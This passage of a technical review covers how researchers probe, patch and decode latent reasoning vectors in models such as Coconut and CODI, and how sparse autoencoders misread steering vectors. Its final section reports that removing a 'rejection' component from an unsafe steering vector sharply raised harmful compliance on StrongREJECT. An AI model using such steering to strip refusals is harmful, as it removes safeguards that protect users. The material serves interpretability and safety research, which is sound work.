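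| SmolLM2-135M | 72.7 | 93.3 | 92.3 |
| SmolLM2-360M | 85.0 | 98.7 | 98.0 |
| SmolLM2-1.7B | 98.3 | 100.0 | 100.0 |

The largest loss was one percentage point, or three of the 300 puzzles. The logit lens suggests why the loss was so small. In GPT-2 with written reasoning, the correct next category was the most probable at the early steps, and the final answer became the most probable only at the last step. In the Coconut version, the final answer dominated from the start. The model had apparently learned to find the answer in one pass through the question, and its latent thoughts only carried that answer forward. They may still matter for a few hard puzzles, since in one test set of 500, the model solved 17 only when it had them.

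The results were different for small models trained from scratch on a simplified version of the puzzles with only 40 tokens. A two-layer model solved 94.5 per cent of them with its latent thoughts and 13.8 per cent without. At intermediate steps, the logit lens showed the correct next node as the most probable, but other nodes that the model could have moved to also kept a good share of the probability, as expected under superposition.

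The 13.8 per cent comes from a single run, and the gap was smaller when Rizvi-Martel and colleagues repeated the training with three random seeds:

| Layers | With latent thoughts (%) | Without latent thoughts (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 96.0 ± 0.9 | 30.9 ± 8.4 |
| 4 | 96.9 ± 1.2 | 33.2 ± 25.0 |
| 8 | 83.4 ± 2.5 | 67.9 ± 5.5 |
| 12 | 71.7 ± 8.8 | 54.4 ± 23.4 |

The two-layer models clearly depend on their latent thoughts, but the evidence is much weaker for deeper models. With 12 layers, the average gap was 17 points with a standard deviation of 27. The training method may also exaggerate the gap, because these models learned to name the first node of the route after one thought, the second after two, and so on. A model without any thoughts may therefore name a node near the start, which would count as wrong even if the model could have worked out the destination.

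Width mattered more than depth. Among models of about 15 million weights, those with 2 layers and 768 dimensions reached 96.0 per cent, and those with 12 layers and 320 dimensions reached 72.4 per cent. This fits the theory of Zhu and colleagues, in which each node needs its own direction. A model with 768 dimensions and 40 tokens has more than enough dimensions for this, but a real language model has far more tokens than dimensions.

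Small models that first learned from written solutions to the puzzles and then received Coconut training still showed superposition, so training on next tokens can't be the only reason the language models lack it. The models trained from scratch also differ from the language models in their vocabulary, the form of the puzzles and the version of Coconut training, and any of these differences could contribute.

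### Training on blended tokens

Reinforcement learning might teach a language model to make better use of blends. The model attempts a problem several times, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. Plain Soft Thinking is unsuitable for this because it always produces the same blends for the same question, so training has no different blends to choose between.

Wu and colleagues had already found a way to vary the blends. They add a random number gₖ, drawn from a Gumbel distribution, to the logarithm of each token's probability and turn the results back into weights:

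wₖ = exp((ln pₖ + gₖ)/τ) / Σⱼ exp((ln pⱼ + gⱼ)/τ)

Suppose the model gives "cats" a probability of 0.6 and "dogs" 0.4, and the random numbers are 0.2 and 1.1. With τ = 0.5, the value Wu and colleagues used, "dogs" gets a weight of 0.73 and becomes the heaviest token. Over many draws, the share in which each token is heaviest matches its probability. As τ approaches zero, the heaviest token's weight approaches 1, and the method becomes ordinary sampling.

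For the three 32-billion-weight models, the last column of the earlier table shows the results of adding this noise to plain Soft Thinking. The noise raised scores from below those of text sampling to between 0.4 and 1.1 points above them. Most of the improvement therefore probably comes from restoring randomness, and only the small remainder could come from the blending itself.

*SofT-GRPO* (Zheng, Gu and colleagues, 2026) used the same noise for reinforcement learning on models with 1.5 to 7 billion weights. Average accuracy was only 0.13 points higher than with the equivalent training on ordinary tokens, but the share of problems solved at least once in 32 attempts was 2.19 points higher. An earlier method by Butt and colleagues adds noise to the blended vector itself. Zheng and colleagues report that this method also raised the share solved within 32 attempts but clearly lowered average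 accuracy. They suspect that this kind of noise can produce vectors that no blend of embeddings could match, and that the training can't identify which tokens contributed to a success.

If training had taught the models to follow several lines of reasoning at once, the gain within a single attempt should have been clear, but it was only 0.13 points. The larger gain over 32 attempts fits the simpler explanation that blended tokens make the attempts more varied. Wu and colleagues doubt that reinforcement learning alone could produce parallel reasoning, because it is limited by what the original model can do, and current models do not produce any for it to reward. They suggest changing the original training instead, for example by having models predict several tokens at a time.

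## What probes read from latent reasoning vectors, and what interventions confirm

Latent thoughts are a good test of reading tools because researchers often know what sensible intermediate steps would be. For example, given the problem "A team has 3 members. They recruit 5 more, and then each member recruits 2 people. How many are there now?", a person would work out 3 + 5 = 8, then 8 × 2 = 16, then 8 + 16 = 24. If a model answers 24 after producing six latent vectors, researchers can look for 8 and 16 in those vectors.

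### Decodable, used and explanatory

Suppose a tool reads the number 16 from the fifth vector. One might then make any of three claims, each stronger than the one before:

- The number is *decodable*: some procedure can work it out from the vector.
- The model *uses* the number: if it were different in the vector, the answer would change.
- The number is *explanatory*: it has the role in the calculation that the reading suggests. If the vector held 20 instead of 16, the model should answer 8 + 20 = 28, and not just some other number.

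If damaging a vector changes the answer, the model relies on that vector, but the change doesn't show what the vector contains. For example, if removing the fifth vector makes the model fail, the model uses something in that vector, but not necessarily the number 16.

A linear probe can't show that the model uses a property, because the probe is not part of the model. For a yes/no property, it computes

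P(property | h) = σ(w · h + b)

where σ converts any number to a value between 0 and 1. Researchers learn the weights w and b after the model is finished, and the model's later layers may not respond to the direction w at all. The logit lens is somewhat closer to the model, although neither Coconut nor CODI applies its output layer to its latent thoughts.

### Controls for a probe

Even the weakest claim needs controls, because a flexible enough probe can learn things that have little to do with the property. One control is to give each possible number a random label, A or B, and keep the same labels for training and testing. The probe can predict these labels only by memorising which number has which. Suppose a probe scores 95 per cent on whether the intermediate result is even and 90 per cent on the random labels. Most of its success then comes from recognising individual numbers, and is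 not evidence that the model represents evenness.

Simpler baselines also help check probe scores. If 70 per cent of the intermediate results in a test are below 50, a probe for "below 50" has to score above 70 per cent, because always predicting "yes" would score 70 per cent. A probe on an untrained model, or on one that never learned to use latent thoughts, shows how much of the score comes from the probe and the task.

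The most important control for latent reasoning is to run the same probe at the end of the question, before the first latent thought. If the probe can already decode 16 there, the latent thoughts may only carry a copy of it. The logit lens needs no training, so the random-label control doesn't apply to it, but the other two controls do.

### Patching intermediate results in CODI

A CODI version of Llama-3.2-1B provides some of the best evidence for an explanatory reading. On problems like the one about the team, the logit lens shows the first intermediate result in the third of six vectors and the second in the fifth. Both appear with high probability even when the model answers incorrectly.

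Patching tests whether the model uses these numbers. Replacing the third or fifth vector with an average over other problems leaves accuracy unchanged if those problems have the same intermediate results, but lowers it if their results differ. At the other positions, neither replacement affects accuracy. Averaging removes most of what is specific to any one problem, so the intermediate result is probably what the model takes from the vector.

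A stricter test replaces the fifth vector with an average vector for a different number and checks whether the model gives the answer which that number implies, such as 28 instead of 24. The model does this much more often than after a random replacement, so disruption alone does not explain the change. It still does not switch very often, because the question still implies the original answer. When averaging blurs the numbers in the question, accuracy falls from 55 per cent to almost zero, and restoring the latent thoughts raises it to only about 20 per cent. On short problems with a fixed structure, the vectors therefore explain part of the calculation, and the model does the rest directly from the question.

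### A result that the model stores but does not use

Liang and Pan (2026), in *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?*, found a clear case in which a number is decodable at positions where the model seems not to use it. They trained a CODI model with three layers on chains of modular arithmetic. Given inputs x₁, x₂, x₃ and so on, the task is to compute

s₁ = x₁, and sₜ = sₜ₋₁ · xₜ + 1 (mod 50)

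"Mod 50" means keeping only the remainder after division by 50. With three inputs, the only intermediate result is s₂, and the answer is s₃.

The logit lens decoded s₂ at all six latent thoughts, with average probabilities between 0.36 and 0.71, and a linear probe predicted it with near certainty at every one. This is consistent with the model computing s₂ and retaining it until the end. Liang and Pan then changed x₂ in the question, so that the model no longer gave the original answer, and copied in the hidden state from the original run at one position at a time. Copying it in at the marker that opens the latent stretch restored the original answer in up to 100 per cent of cases. The first latent thought restored it in about 80 per cent, and the second in about 70 per cent in the earlier layers. The later latent thoughts never restored it.

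So the model mostly takes s₂ from the marker and the first two thoughts, and the later thoughts seem to hold copies that it doesn't use. Restoring a single copy might also fail because the unrestored ones outweigh it, so the experiment doesn't show that the later copies have no effect. A probe could already read s₂ at the opening marker, which precedes every latent thought, so running the probe on the input would have shown that the model finds s₂ before its latent reasoning begins.

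The last input, x₃, bypasses the latent thoughts. Restoring hidden states at the latent thoughts never undid the effect of changing x₃, whereas restoring the state just before the answer undid it completely. The model combines s₂ with x₃ only at the end, so an auditor who read only the latent thoughts would miss part of the calculation.

In three-step chains, both intermediate results were decodable. In chains of four or more steps, usually only the last one or two were, and giving the model up to 20 latent thoughts instead of six did not change this. Liang and Pan explain the pattern by how much the answer depends on early values. Modulo 50, multiplying by 10 and adding 1 turns 3, 8 and 13 all into 31, so the answer no longer depends on which of them came before that step. If the modulus is prime, no step loses information in this way, and the answer depends on every input.

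| Modulus | Multipliers that lose information | Written reasoning (%) | CODI (%) | No reasoning steps (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 41 (prime) | 0 of 40 | 100.0 | 8.7 | 5.4 |
| 43 (prime) | 0 of 42 | 28.7 | 8.6 | 5.3 |
| 49 | 6 of 48 | 100.0 | 20.0 | 8.5 |
| 50 | 29 of 49 | 100.0 | 44.0 | 25.8 |
| 48 | 31 of 47 | 100.0 | 91.1 | 45.6 |

CODI does well when a short summary of what came before is enough. With a modulus of 41, it mostly failed and the logit lens no longer revealed the last intermediate result, although a model that wrote out its steps solved every problem. So the readable steps on short problems are not evidence that CODI works through long problems the same way.

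### Recovering whole solutions

The tests described so far targeted individual numbers, but Dilgren and Wiegreffe tried to recover complete solutions from Coconut and CODI versions of GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-1B. They first checked whether the models needed their latent thoughts by inserting the marker that ends latent reasoning earlier than usual. Because a model could give its final answer early by luck, then switch away and back, they also recorded the point after which the answer stayed the same. On two sets of logic puzzles, the models rarely needed any latent thoughts to settle on an answer, which agrees with what Rizvi-Martel and colleagues found for Coconut. Models that reasoned in writing needed 47 to 98 per cent of their written reasoning.

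Latent reasoning models had outperformed models trained to answer immediately, but the comparison was unfair because only the latent reasoning models saw worked solutions in training. Dilgren and Wiegreffe therefore trained models that could each use the same weights to answer directly, after written reasoning, or after latent thoughts. On the logic puzzles, Coconut no longer outperformed direct answering, and CODI scored within 0.4 percentage points of it.

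On GSM8K, the models did need some of their latent thoughts, so Dilgren and Wiegreffe looked for solutions in those thoughts. They searched backwards from the answer through the ten most probable tokens at each latent thought. For a solution such as 10 × 3 = 30, 5 × 8 = 40, 30 + 40 = 70, they checked whether 30 and 40 appeared before 70, and whether the numbers used to compute 30 and 40 appeared earlier still. The search ignored + and ×, which rarely appear among these tokens.

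For the GPT-2 version of Coconut, this search found the reference solution in 54 per cent of correctly answered problems. The figure rose to 65 per cent when other valid solutions counted, and to 93 per cent when the search could also take numbers from the question. The other three models' latent thoughts mostly show results rather than the numbers used to calculate them, so the figure was 65 to 71 per cent with numbers from the question but only 8 to 17 per cent without.

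With ten tokens at each of several positions, some matches will occur by chance. To measure how often, Dilgren and Wiegreffe searched for five solutions from other problems with the same number of steps, and found at least one of them only 2 to 8 per cent of the time. The correct solution therefore appears much more often than one from another problem. The correct solution also appeared in 24 to 36 per cent of the problems the models got wrong, so its presence does not show that the model followed it.

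This search requires the solution in advance, which an auditor usually does not have. Dilgren and Wiegreffe's second method takes the most probable whole number at each latent thought and lists the calculations that could have produced it. If a vector shows 30, for example, 10 × 3 is a candidate. The method then changes one of the numbers in the question, say 10 to 11, and checks whether the vector now shows 33. It makes three such changes per step and combines the confirmed steps into a solution.

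On 460 suitable problems, this method confirmed a complete solution for 93 per cent of correct answers from the GPT-2 version of Coconut when at least one change per step had to succeed, 84 per cent when two did and 67 per cent when all three did. The rate was up to 62 percentage points lower for wrong answers, so a missing solution could serve as a warning that the answer may be wrong. The warning would be less informative with Llama, where Coconut's confirmation rate was up to 49 points lower than with GPT-2.

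Dilgren and Wiegreffe call these solutions verified, but their test shows only that the number in the vector depends on the numbers in the question in the expected way. It does not change the vector, so it can't show that the answer depends on the vector. The later copies of s₂ in Liang and Pan's model might well pass this test, although restoring them had no effect on the answer. The strongest evidence would combine both tests to show that the question determines the vector's content and that this content determines the answer.

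### Are latent thoughts compressed steps?

In *Unlocking the Black Box of Latent Reasoning*, Chang, Bai and colleagues (2026) conclude that latent thoughts are compressed, faithful representations of reasoning steps. They studied models with 3 to 8 billion weights, which are larger than those the other groups studied. Their main probe is a linear map that uses the latent thoughts for a step to predict the model's hidden state at the end of the corresponding written step. The cosine similarity to the true states was 0.61 higher for the predictions than for the latent thoughts themselves. The output layer also ranked the right token first for 38 per cent of the steps, which was better than chance.

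The baselines are too weak for that conclusion. A trained map can easily beat the unchanged latent thoughts if the two kinds of state occupy different regions of the space. Hidden states also often share a large common component, so a map that always predicted the average state might have a high cosine similarity too. A better baseline would be the same kind of map trained on hidden states from the question. If it predicted the written steps equally well, the latent thoughts would add nothing to the prediction.

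Chang and colleagues also intervened on the vectors:

| Intervention | Answers that changed (%) |
|---|---|
| Removing all latent thoughts | 10.7 |
| Removing all but the first | 8.7 |
| Moving an early latent thought in the direction that most favours the correct answer | 24.1 |
| Replacing all latent thoughts with those from another problem | 2.5 |
| Replacing written reasoning with that from another problem | 95.0 |

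The model clearly uses its latent thoughts to some extent. But the edit in the third row would work on any vector that affects the answer, whatever the vector contains. The replacement test is the most direct test of whether latent thoughts hold the steps of a solution. If they do, replacing them with latent thoughts from another problem should produce that problem's answer, or at least a wrong one. Swapping in written reasoning from another problem nearly always changed the answer, but swapping in latent thoughts almost never did.

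Chang and colleagues nevertheless see the replacement test as evidence that latent thoughts transfer a plan, because the answer moved towards the other problem's answer in 48.3 per cent of cases, against 30.0 per cent for written reasoning. But if the answer can only move towards the other problem's answer or away from it, 48.3 per cent is about what chance would produce.

They regard improvements in accuracy as further confirmation. Several kinds of edit based on their probes raised accuracy by 0.4 to 1.8 percentage points. These gains are small, but they were positive for every model and test, so they are probably not noise. They show that edits can improve the vectors, but not that the vectors encode reasoning steps.

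Aswal, Ferraz and colleagues (2026), in *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations*, come close to the opposite conclusion, because they found the supposed signs of latent reasoning in models that should not have them. One comparison model was trained like Coconut, but its latent positions held learned tokens, identical for every question, instead of fed-back hidden states. Another was a Coconut model trained with its stages in shuffled order. They also added latent positions to an untrained model and to one trained only on written reasoning. The table shows how often the tokens decoded at the latent positions included a correct intermediate result on GSM8K, and how accurate the models were with and without latent thoughts.

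| Model | Decoded a correct result, GPT-2 (%) | Accuracy, GPT-2 (%) | Without latent thoughts, GPT-2 (%) | Decoded a correct result, Llama (%) | Accuracy, Llama (%) | Without latent thoughts, Llama (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No task training | 0.4 | 1.4 | – | 30.7 | 7.7 | – |
| Written reasoning | 28.2 | 41.9 | – | 27.4 | 53.3 | – |
| Learned tokens | 62.1 | 26.4 | 21.4 | 58.2 | 26.8 | 3.9 |
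| Coconut | 45.4 | 35.7 | 7.7 | 72.5 | 33.2 | 12.1 |
| Coconut, stages mixed | 42.1 | 30.8 | 39.1 | 9.0 | 51.7 | 49.4 |
| CODI | 41.5 | 41.8 | about 25 | 30.2 | 44.6 | 23.5 |

How much one can decode from a model's latent thoughts is a poor guide to how much the model depends on them. Among the GPT-2 models, the one with learned tokens had the most readable positions but lost only five points without them. The model with mixed stages also had readable latent thoughts, but did better without them. With Llama, an untrained model showed correct results about as often as CODI did.

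However, averaging over all positions hides a difference. At the first position, CODI with Llama showed a correct result 72 per cent of the time, compared with 34 per cent for the untrained model, but at the third position CODI almost never showed one. The CODI version of GPT-2 alternates more sharply, between over 70 per cent at one position and under 1 per cent at the next. This fits the patching evidence that CODI keeps its results at particular positions.

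The learned-token model also computes at the latent positions. Its inputs there are fixed, but its hidden states vary because each layer takes in information from the question. With Llama, accuracy fell from 26.8 to 3.9 per cent without these positions, so much of the model's computation must happen there. The model's readable results are evidence against the view that such results come from feeding hidden states back, but they don't rule out that the model computes with them.

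Aswal and colleagues also measured influence by patching. They ran the model on a question, then on a different question with another answer, and restored hidden states from the first run in the second. Recovery is

1 − (divergence after restoring) / (divergence before restoring)

where divergence is the difference between the output probabilities and those of the first run. A value of 1 means full recovery. For the GPT-2 version of CODI on arithmetic, restoring the whole question lowered the divergence from 10.5 to 4.2, a recovery of 0.6. Restoring all the latent thoughts together recovered even more, but restoring single ones had little effect. On the logic puzzles, restoring the latent thoughts recovered nothing.

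The same test showed that latent thoughts strongly influence the GPT-2 model with mixed stages, although that model is more accurate without them. A vector can therefore influence a model and make it less accurate, which neither a probe nor a removal test would show on its own.

Influence was also concentrated in a few directions. Aswal and colleagues calculated how strongly the loss responded to changes in each latent thought and kept the directions that accounted for 95 per cent of that sensitivity. For the GPT-2 version of CODI on arithmetic, these were about 36 of 768 directions on average. Removing them lowered accuracy, while removing the same number of random ones had almost no effect, which indicates that the model uses these directions but not what they represent.

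Both papers find that latent thoughts contain decodable information about the reasoning steps and affect the answers to arithmetic problems. Their figures for the strength of this effect don't conflict, because they come from models of different sizes. The papers disagree about whether readability and influence together make a reading faithful. Aswal and colleagues have the better argument, since models with similar readings depended on their latent thoughts to very different degrees. But their general warning doesn't refute a reading that has passed a more specific test, such as patching a chosen number into CODI and getting the predicted answer.

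### Vectors optimised for a single problem

LatentSeek, the method from *Seek in the Dark*, produces vectors that are easy to read, because the output layer turns each vector zₜ into a token xₜ before the model continues. Li and colleagues write the probability of a whole solution, for the first N vectors and the text that follows, as

P(x | z, question) = ∏ₜ≤N P(xₜ | zₜ) · ∏ₜ>N P(xₜ | earlier tokens, question)

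The vectors appear only in the first product. After the output layer chooses the first N tokens, the model no longer receives the vectors, so they can affect the answer only through those tokens.

The method adjusts the vectors with the policy gradient, a standard technique in reinforcement learning. Once the model has graded its solution with a reward R, each vector moves by

zₜ ← zₜ + η · R · ∇ log P(xₜ | zₜ)

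where η is the step size and ∇ is the direction in which the token's log-probability rises fastest. Because the output layer is a matrix followed by softmax, this direction has a simple form. It is the token's row in the unembedding matrix minus the average of all rows, weighted by their probabilities. Li and colleagues use rewards between −1 and 0, so the method never reinforces a token. After a bad grade it makes the chosen tokens less likely, and after a perfect grade it leaves them alone.

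A small example shows how this changes the text. Suppose there are two tokens, "add" with the row (1, 0) and "subtract" with the row (0, 1), and the current vector is (0.4, 0). The scores are 0.4 and 0, so "add" has a probability of about 0.6. Its row minus the weighted average is

(1, 0) − (0.6, 0.4) = (0.4, −0.4)

With a reward of −1 and a step size of 1, the vector moves to (0, 0.4), which makes "subtract" the more probable token. In effect, the method searches for better text and uses the vectors to select which words to change.

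The search updates each vector independently. Li and colleagues chose this because the search would otherwise concentrate on the first vector, on which all later ones depend. In ordinary writing, changing one word affects the choice of the next, but here the next vector still reflects the original wording. This mismatch probably explains why the resulting steps often make no sense.

The search usually takes fewer than three rounds. When Li and colleagues replaced the model's own grades with a check against the correct answer, accuracy was on average 19 points higher than with ordinary written reasoning. This is an upper limit on what the search could achieve in practice, because a search that can check against the right answer can continue until it finds it. Li and colleagues also warn that changing too many vectors can make the text incoherent and the model's own grades unreliable.

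Reading LatentSeek's vectors through the output layer therefore repeats a step that the model itself takes, unlike an ordinary probe, and one can check the reading by giving the model the same tokens as text. If the system always picks the most probable token, any two vectors with the same top token have the same effect. But knowing the exact text does not explain why a senseless sequence leads to the right answer.

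### How far the findings carry over

This exact reading depends on where the vectors enter the model. A soft prompt goes directly into the first layer, without an output layer reducing it to tokens. If LatentSeek fed its vectors back as inputs, as Coconut does, the differences its output layer now discards could also affect the answer.

The readable results in Coconut and CODI probably depend on training with written solutions, which Dilgren and Wiegreffe concede may be why the output layer can decode so much. Liang and Pan found some direct evidence for this in CODI. The pattern of readable results remained when they removed only the loss term that pulls CODI's hidden states towards its teacher's, but disappeared when they also removed the training on written steps. A freely optimised vector has no such supervision, so decoding 16 from a latent thought gives little reason to expect readable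 content in a soft prompt.

The experiments are also harder to repeat on optimised vectors. A latent reasoning model produces new vectors for every question, so researchers can train a probe on thousands of them, or average those that share an intermediate result. A soft prompt is a single set of vectors for a whole task, so researchers usually have no list of intermediate results to look for and no natural group of similar vectors to average.

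The distinction between the three claims still applies to soft prompts, but the difficult part is different. For latent thoughts, much of the work is finding out whether the model uses them at all. If a soft prompt raises accuracy, we already know the model uses it. We still have to show that a description of the prompt predicts how the model's behaviour changes, including on inputs that weren't used to optimise the prompt.

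## Breaking a vector into features with sparse autoencoders

A probe can only test for a property chosen in advance, and for an optimised vector there is often no list of properties to choose from. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns thousands of features from data, and for any new vector it returns the few that supposedly make it up. Standard SAEs can't give a feature a negative coefficient, so an auditor can't use one to read a steering vector as "formal tone, plus legal vocabulary, minus humour". For short vectors, they also return almost the same features whatever the vector contains.

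### What an SAE computes and what a label rests on

The encoder turns a hidden state a into a long list of numbers f, one per feature. The decoder turns this list back into an approximation â of the hidden state:

f = σ(W_enc a + b_enc)

â = W_dec f + b_dec

The two matrices W and the two biases b are fixed after training, and the SAE adds the biases whatever the input is. The function σ sets negative numbers to zero, and in some versions also small positive ones, so no feature can have a negative activation. Each column of W_dec is the direction of one feature. A common training loss is the squared reconstruction error plus a penalty that keeps most activations at zero:

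loss = ‖a − â‖² + λ Σ fᵢ

*Steering LLMs?* (2026) describes an SAE as a set of linear probes without known labels, in which the encoder detects and the decoder generates. It also says that the list of features may be incomplete. People usually label a feature afterwards by looking for what the texts that activate it most have in common. Such a label describes what activates the encoder, but for a constructed vector we need to know what adding the feature's direction to a hidden state does.

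Labels can be wrong even as descriptions of text. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) selected the 100 features that best separated written reasoning from other text in each of 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset. They inserted a few of the tokens that most strongly activated each feature into text without reasoning, which activated 45 to 90 per cent of the features. For the rest, a language model wrote non-reasoning texts that activated the feature and paraphrases of reasoning that did not. No feature met all their criteria for representing reasoning.

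The penalty in the loss may be partly responsible. Suppose the feature directions are at right angles and λ is 1. The loss is lowest when each activation equals the hidden state's component along that direction minus 0.5, or zero if the component is smaller than 0.5. If the word "wait" contributes a component of 3 along one direction, the activation is 2.5. If the reasoning contributes a vector that also has length 3 but is spread evenly over 100 directions, each component is 0.3 and all the activations are zero. Ma and colleagues prove a general version of this result, which they offer as motivation for their tests and not as a full account of how SAEs learn.

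### The zero-vector test

In *Can sparse autoencoders be used to decompose and interpret steering vectors?*, Mayne, Yang and Mahdi (2024) studied a steering vector for corrigibility, the willingness to accept correction. They used 290 pairs of prompts to compute the vector and 50 to test it. Both prompts in a pair contain the same multiple-choice question, such as whether the model consents to being less helpful to users who don't pay, but one ends with the corrigible answer and the other with the alternative. The vector is the average difference between the two prompts' hidden states at the answer.

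They used the instruction-tuned version of Google's Gemma 2 2B and took the vector from layer 14, where steering worked best. The SAE came from Gemma Scope, a public collection. It has 16,384 features, of which 173 are active on average.

Mayne and colleagues then gave the SAE a vector of zeros. A correct decomposition of this vector has no features. But W_enc times zero is zero, so the encoder outputs f = σ(b_enc), which depends only on the bias. The table shows every feature that was among the top five for either vector.

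| Feature | Activation, corrigibility vector | Activation, zero vector | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4888 | 95.04 | 89.06 | 5.98 |
| 15603 | 36.34 | 35.94 | 0.40 |
| 12695 | 22.64 | at most 10.74 | at least 11.90 |
| 7589 | 18.89 | 19.80 | −0.91 |
| 2350 | 11.35 | 10.74 | 0.61 |
| 15471 | at most 11.35 | 11.84 | at most −0.49 |

The steering vector contributes about 6 of the top feature's 95 units of activation. Only feature 12695 gets much of its activation from the vector, and it ranks third, behind two features that would activate without the vector. Mayne and colleagues repeated the test with six other behaviours, including sycophancy and refusal, and the same two features, 4888 and 15603, ranked first and second every time. An auditor who relied on the top features would therefore describe all seven vectors in nearly the same way.

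(The paper gives the encoder bias of feature 4888 as 86.20, although by the equation above it should equal the zero vector's 89.06. Some SAEs subtract the decoder bias from the input before encoding it, as in the formula in *Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026), which could explain the gap.)

### Why making the vector longer does not help

The bias dominates partly because steering vectors are much shorter than hidden states. Scaling a vector up to a normal length does not necessarily give normal feature activations. Multiplying the corrigibility vector by ten, for example, would raise its contribution to feature 4888 from about 6 to 60 and the total from 95 to about 149, whereas this feature stays close to zero on ordinary text.

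This happens because hidden states share a large component, m, whatever the text. On random prompts, m is strongly negative in the direction of feature 4888, and during training the SAE learned a positive bias that cancels it. The two hidden states in a pair are m + p and m + n, so their difference is p − n, which has no m to cancel the bias. Scaling the difference doesn't restore m.

One could also subtract the zero vector's values before applying σ. This removes the bias exactly and leaves W_enc v, the vector's dot product with each encoder direction. It is a useful check, but it doesn't decompose the vector into a few parts, because most of the 16,384 dot products will be nonzero. Many encoder directions also overlap, so one component of the vector can show up under several features.

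### Negative components

If hidden states are sums of features with non-negative weights, as an SAE assumes, the difference between two of them must usually have negative weights as well:

Σ pᵢdᵢ − Σ nᵢdᵢ = Σ (pᵢ − nᵢ)dᵢ

Here dᵢ is the direction of feature i, and the feature's weight is negative whenever it is more active on the second prompt. In the corrigibility data, 51.2 per cent of the features active on either kind of prompt had negative weights. For each of the seven behaviours, between 44 and 58 of the 100 features with the largest differences had negative weights. Much of these vectors' effect is therefore to suppress features, and the SAE gives each of those features an activation of zero.

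A negative component can also appear as a positive activation of a different feature. Feature 14004 is strongly active on the non-corrigible answers but not on the corrigible ones, so the vector points away from it. Its direction has a cosine similarity of −0.82 with that of feature 3517. A vector consisting only of −1 times the direction of 14004 therefore has a projection of (−1) × (−0.82) = 0.82 onto 3517. The SAE gives 14004 an activation of zero and 3517 a positive activation, even though 3517 is rarely active on either kind of answer.

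We can recover some of this information by reading the values before σ sets the negative ones to zero. *Beyond a Bag of Features* does this for ordinary prompts to find out why features disappear when someone adds adjectives to a noun. It treats a value near zero as weak alignment with the feature and a strongly negative value as suppression. But these values aren't enough to tell whether a steering vector suppresses feature 14004 or promotes feature 3517.

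Mayne and colleagues suggest that both descriptions may be right, depending on the hidden state. Adding the vector reduces feature 14004 if it is active, but may activate feature 3517 if neither feature is active. There might then be no single description of the vector that fits all inputs. They did not test this, but the possibility is another reason to check a description on inputs unlike those that produced the vector.

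### Which problems affect optimised vectors

The vectors in these experiments are averages of differences, not optimised vectors. The bias problem carries over to optimised steering vectors because it doesn't depend on the subtraction itself. A steering vector is added to a hidden state that already contains the common component m, so the vector doesn't need to include m. Some training methods also start from a vector of zeros, for which the SAE's output is exactly the zero-vector result. The output stays close to that result while the vector is short.

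The argument about negative components applies only partly to optimised vectors. The derivation above subtracts one hidden state from another, so it doesn't show that optimised vectors have negative components, or that about half their large components are negative. But gradient descent can move a vector in any direction, including away from a feature, and an SAE would misrepresent the resulting vector in the same way.

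Soft prompts and blended embeddings enter the model before the first layer, so one would run the SAE on the hidden states the model computes from them. Those hidden states may contain the common component, which would avoid the zero-vector problem. A blend at least keeps whatever all token embeddings share, because its weights sum to one. The hidden states might still be unlike any that come from text. No SAE analysis of soft prompts or blended embeddings appears to have been published, so we don't know how well SAE features describe them.

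### Other ways to find the components

Some methods keep the SAE's directions but replace its encoder with a search. In *gradient pursuit*, the search picks the direction that best matches the vector, adjusts the weights of all directions picked so far to reduce the error, and repeats this on what is left:

minimise ‖v − Σ cᵢdᵢ‖², with only a few weights cᵢ different from zero

The search doesn't use an encoder bias, but if the weights must be positive, it makes the same mistake with feature 3517. For the vector −d₁₄₀₀₄, it would choose 3517 with a weight of 0.82 and leave an unexplained remainder of length √(1 − 0.82²) ≈ 0.57. Allowing negative weights gives the exact answer here, but a vector halfway between +3517 and −14004 fits both equally well.

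A related method starts from the encoder's output and then optimises the weights. It was a response to failures that Mayne and colleagues review. In one case, SAE reconstructions of vectors for tasks such as translating English into Spanish worked much worse than the original vectors. In another, removing features that looked irrelevant sometimes improved steering.

Mayne and colleagues propose running the SAE on both hidden states in each pair and subtracting afterwards:

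average of f(a⁺) − f(a⁻)

The SAE then receives only ordinary hidden states, feature 4888 is close to zero on both sides, and the subtraction can produce negative weights. They used this calculation to count the negative features above. However, each difference contains two reconstruction errors, and they had not yet tested whether a vector rebuilt from these weights steers like the original. The method also needs two sides to subtract, which an optimised vector doesn't have. The closest substitute would be to compare a hidden state's features with and without the vector added. This also keeps m in the input, but strong steering may push the sum off-distribution.

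### Naming components by their effect

Hiramatsu, Atarashi and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Steering Vectors*, train a new SAE on the differences themselves. Their method works as follows:

1. Collect hidden states from two sets of texts, for example answers to medical questions and general answers.
2. Pair each hidden state from the first set with the most similar one from the second, and subtract.
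3. Train an SAE with only 16 features on these differences. It has no decoder bias, so each reconstruction is purely a sum of feature directions.
4. Steer the model with each direction, and have a language model name what has changed in the answers.
5. Check the name on 128 new instructions, and discard directions that don't fit their names, are irrelevant to the dataset, or duplicate others.

The SAE receives only the kind of input it was trained on, and it can learn a separate direction for suppressing a concept. The directions' names also describe their effects on the output, which is closer to what an auditor needs than a list of texts that activate them.

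In a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, the medical vector split into components for cell signalling, treatments, research findings and diseases. To measure consistency, Hiramatsu and colleagues had a language model name the main change in each of 128 steered answers, then calculated how similar the names were. Across two layers in each of two models, the average similarity was 0.14 to 0.21 for the whole medical vectors and 0.33 to 0.46 for their components. Random differences that passed the same filter were also more consistent than the whole vector, so part of the improvement came from discarding unsuitable directions.

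An "unsafe" vector was computed as the average hidden state on harmful exchanges minus the average on safe ones. Steering with it barely increased the models' compliance with harmful requests. Some of its component directions made the model call a request illegal or withhold details. Hiramatsu and colleagues removed one of these directions from the vector and measured compliance using StrongREJECT, a benchmark on which a higher score means more harmful help.

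| Model and layer | No steering | Whole vector | Vector without the rejection component |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, layer 13 | 0.018 | 0.057 | 0.352 |
| Qwen, layer 20 | 0.022 | 0.020 | 0.046 |
| Llama, layer 15 | 0.015 | 0.014 | 0.084 |
| Llama, layer 23 | 0.015 | 0.006 | 0.008 |

In the first case the effect is large and matches what the component's name predicts. In the last case there is almost no effect. Someone who tested only the whole vector would have concluded that it was nearly harmless, whereas knowing only how it was made would have led them to expect more harm.

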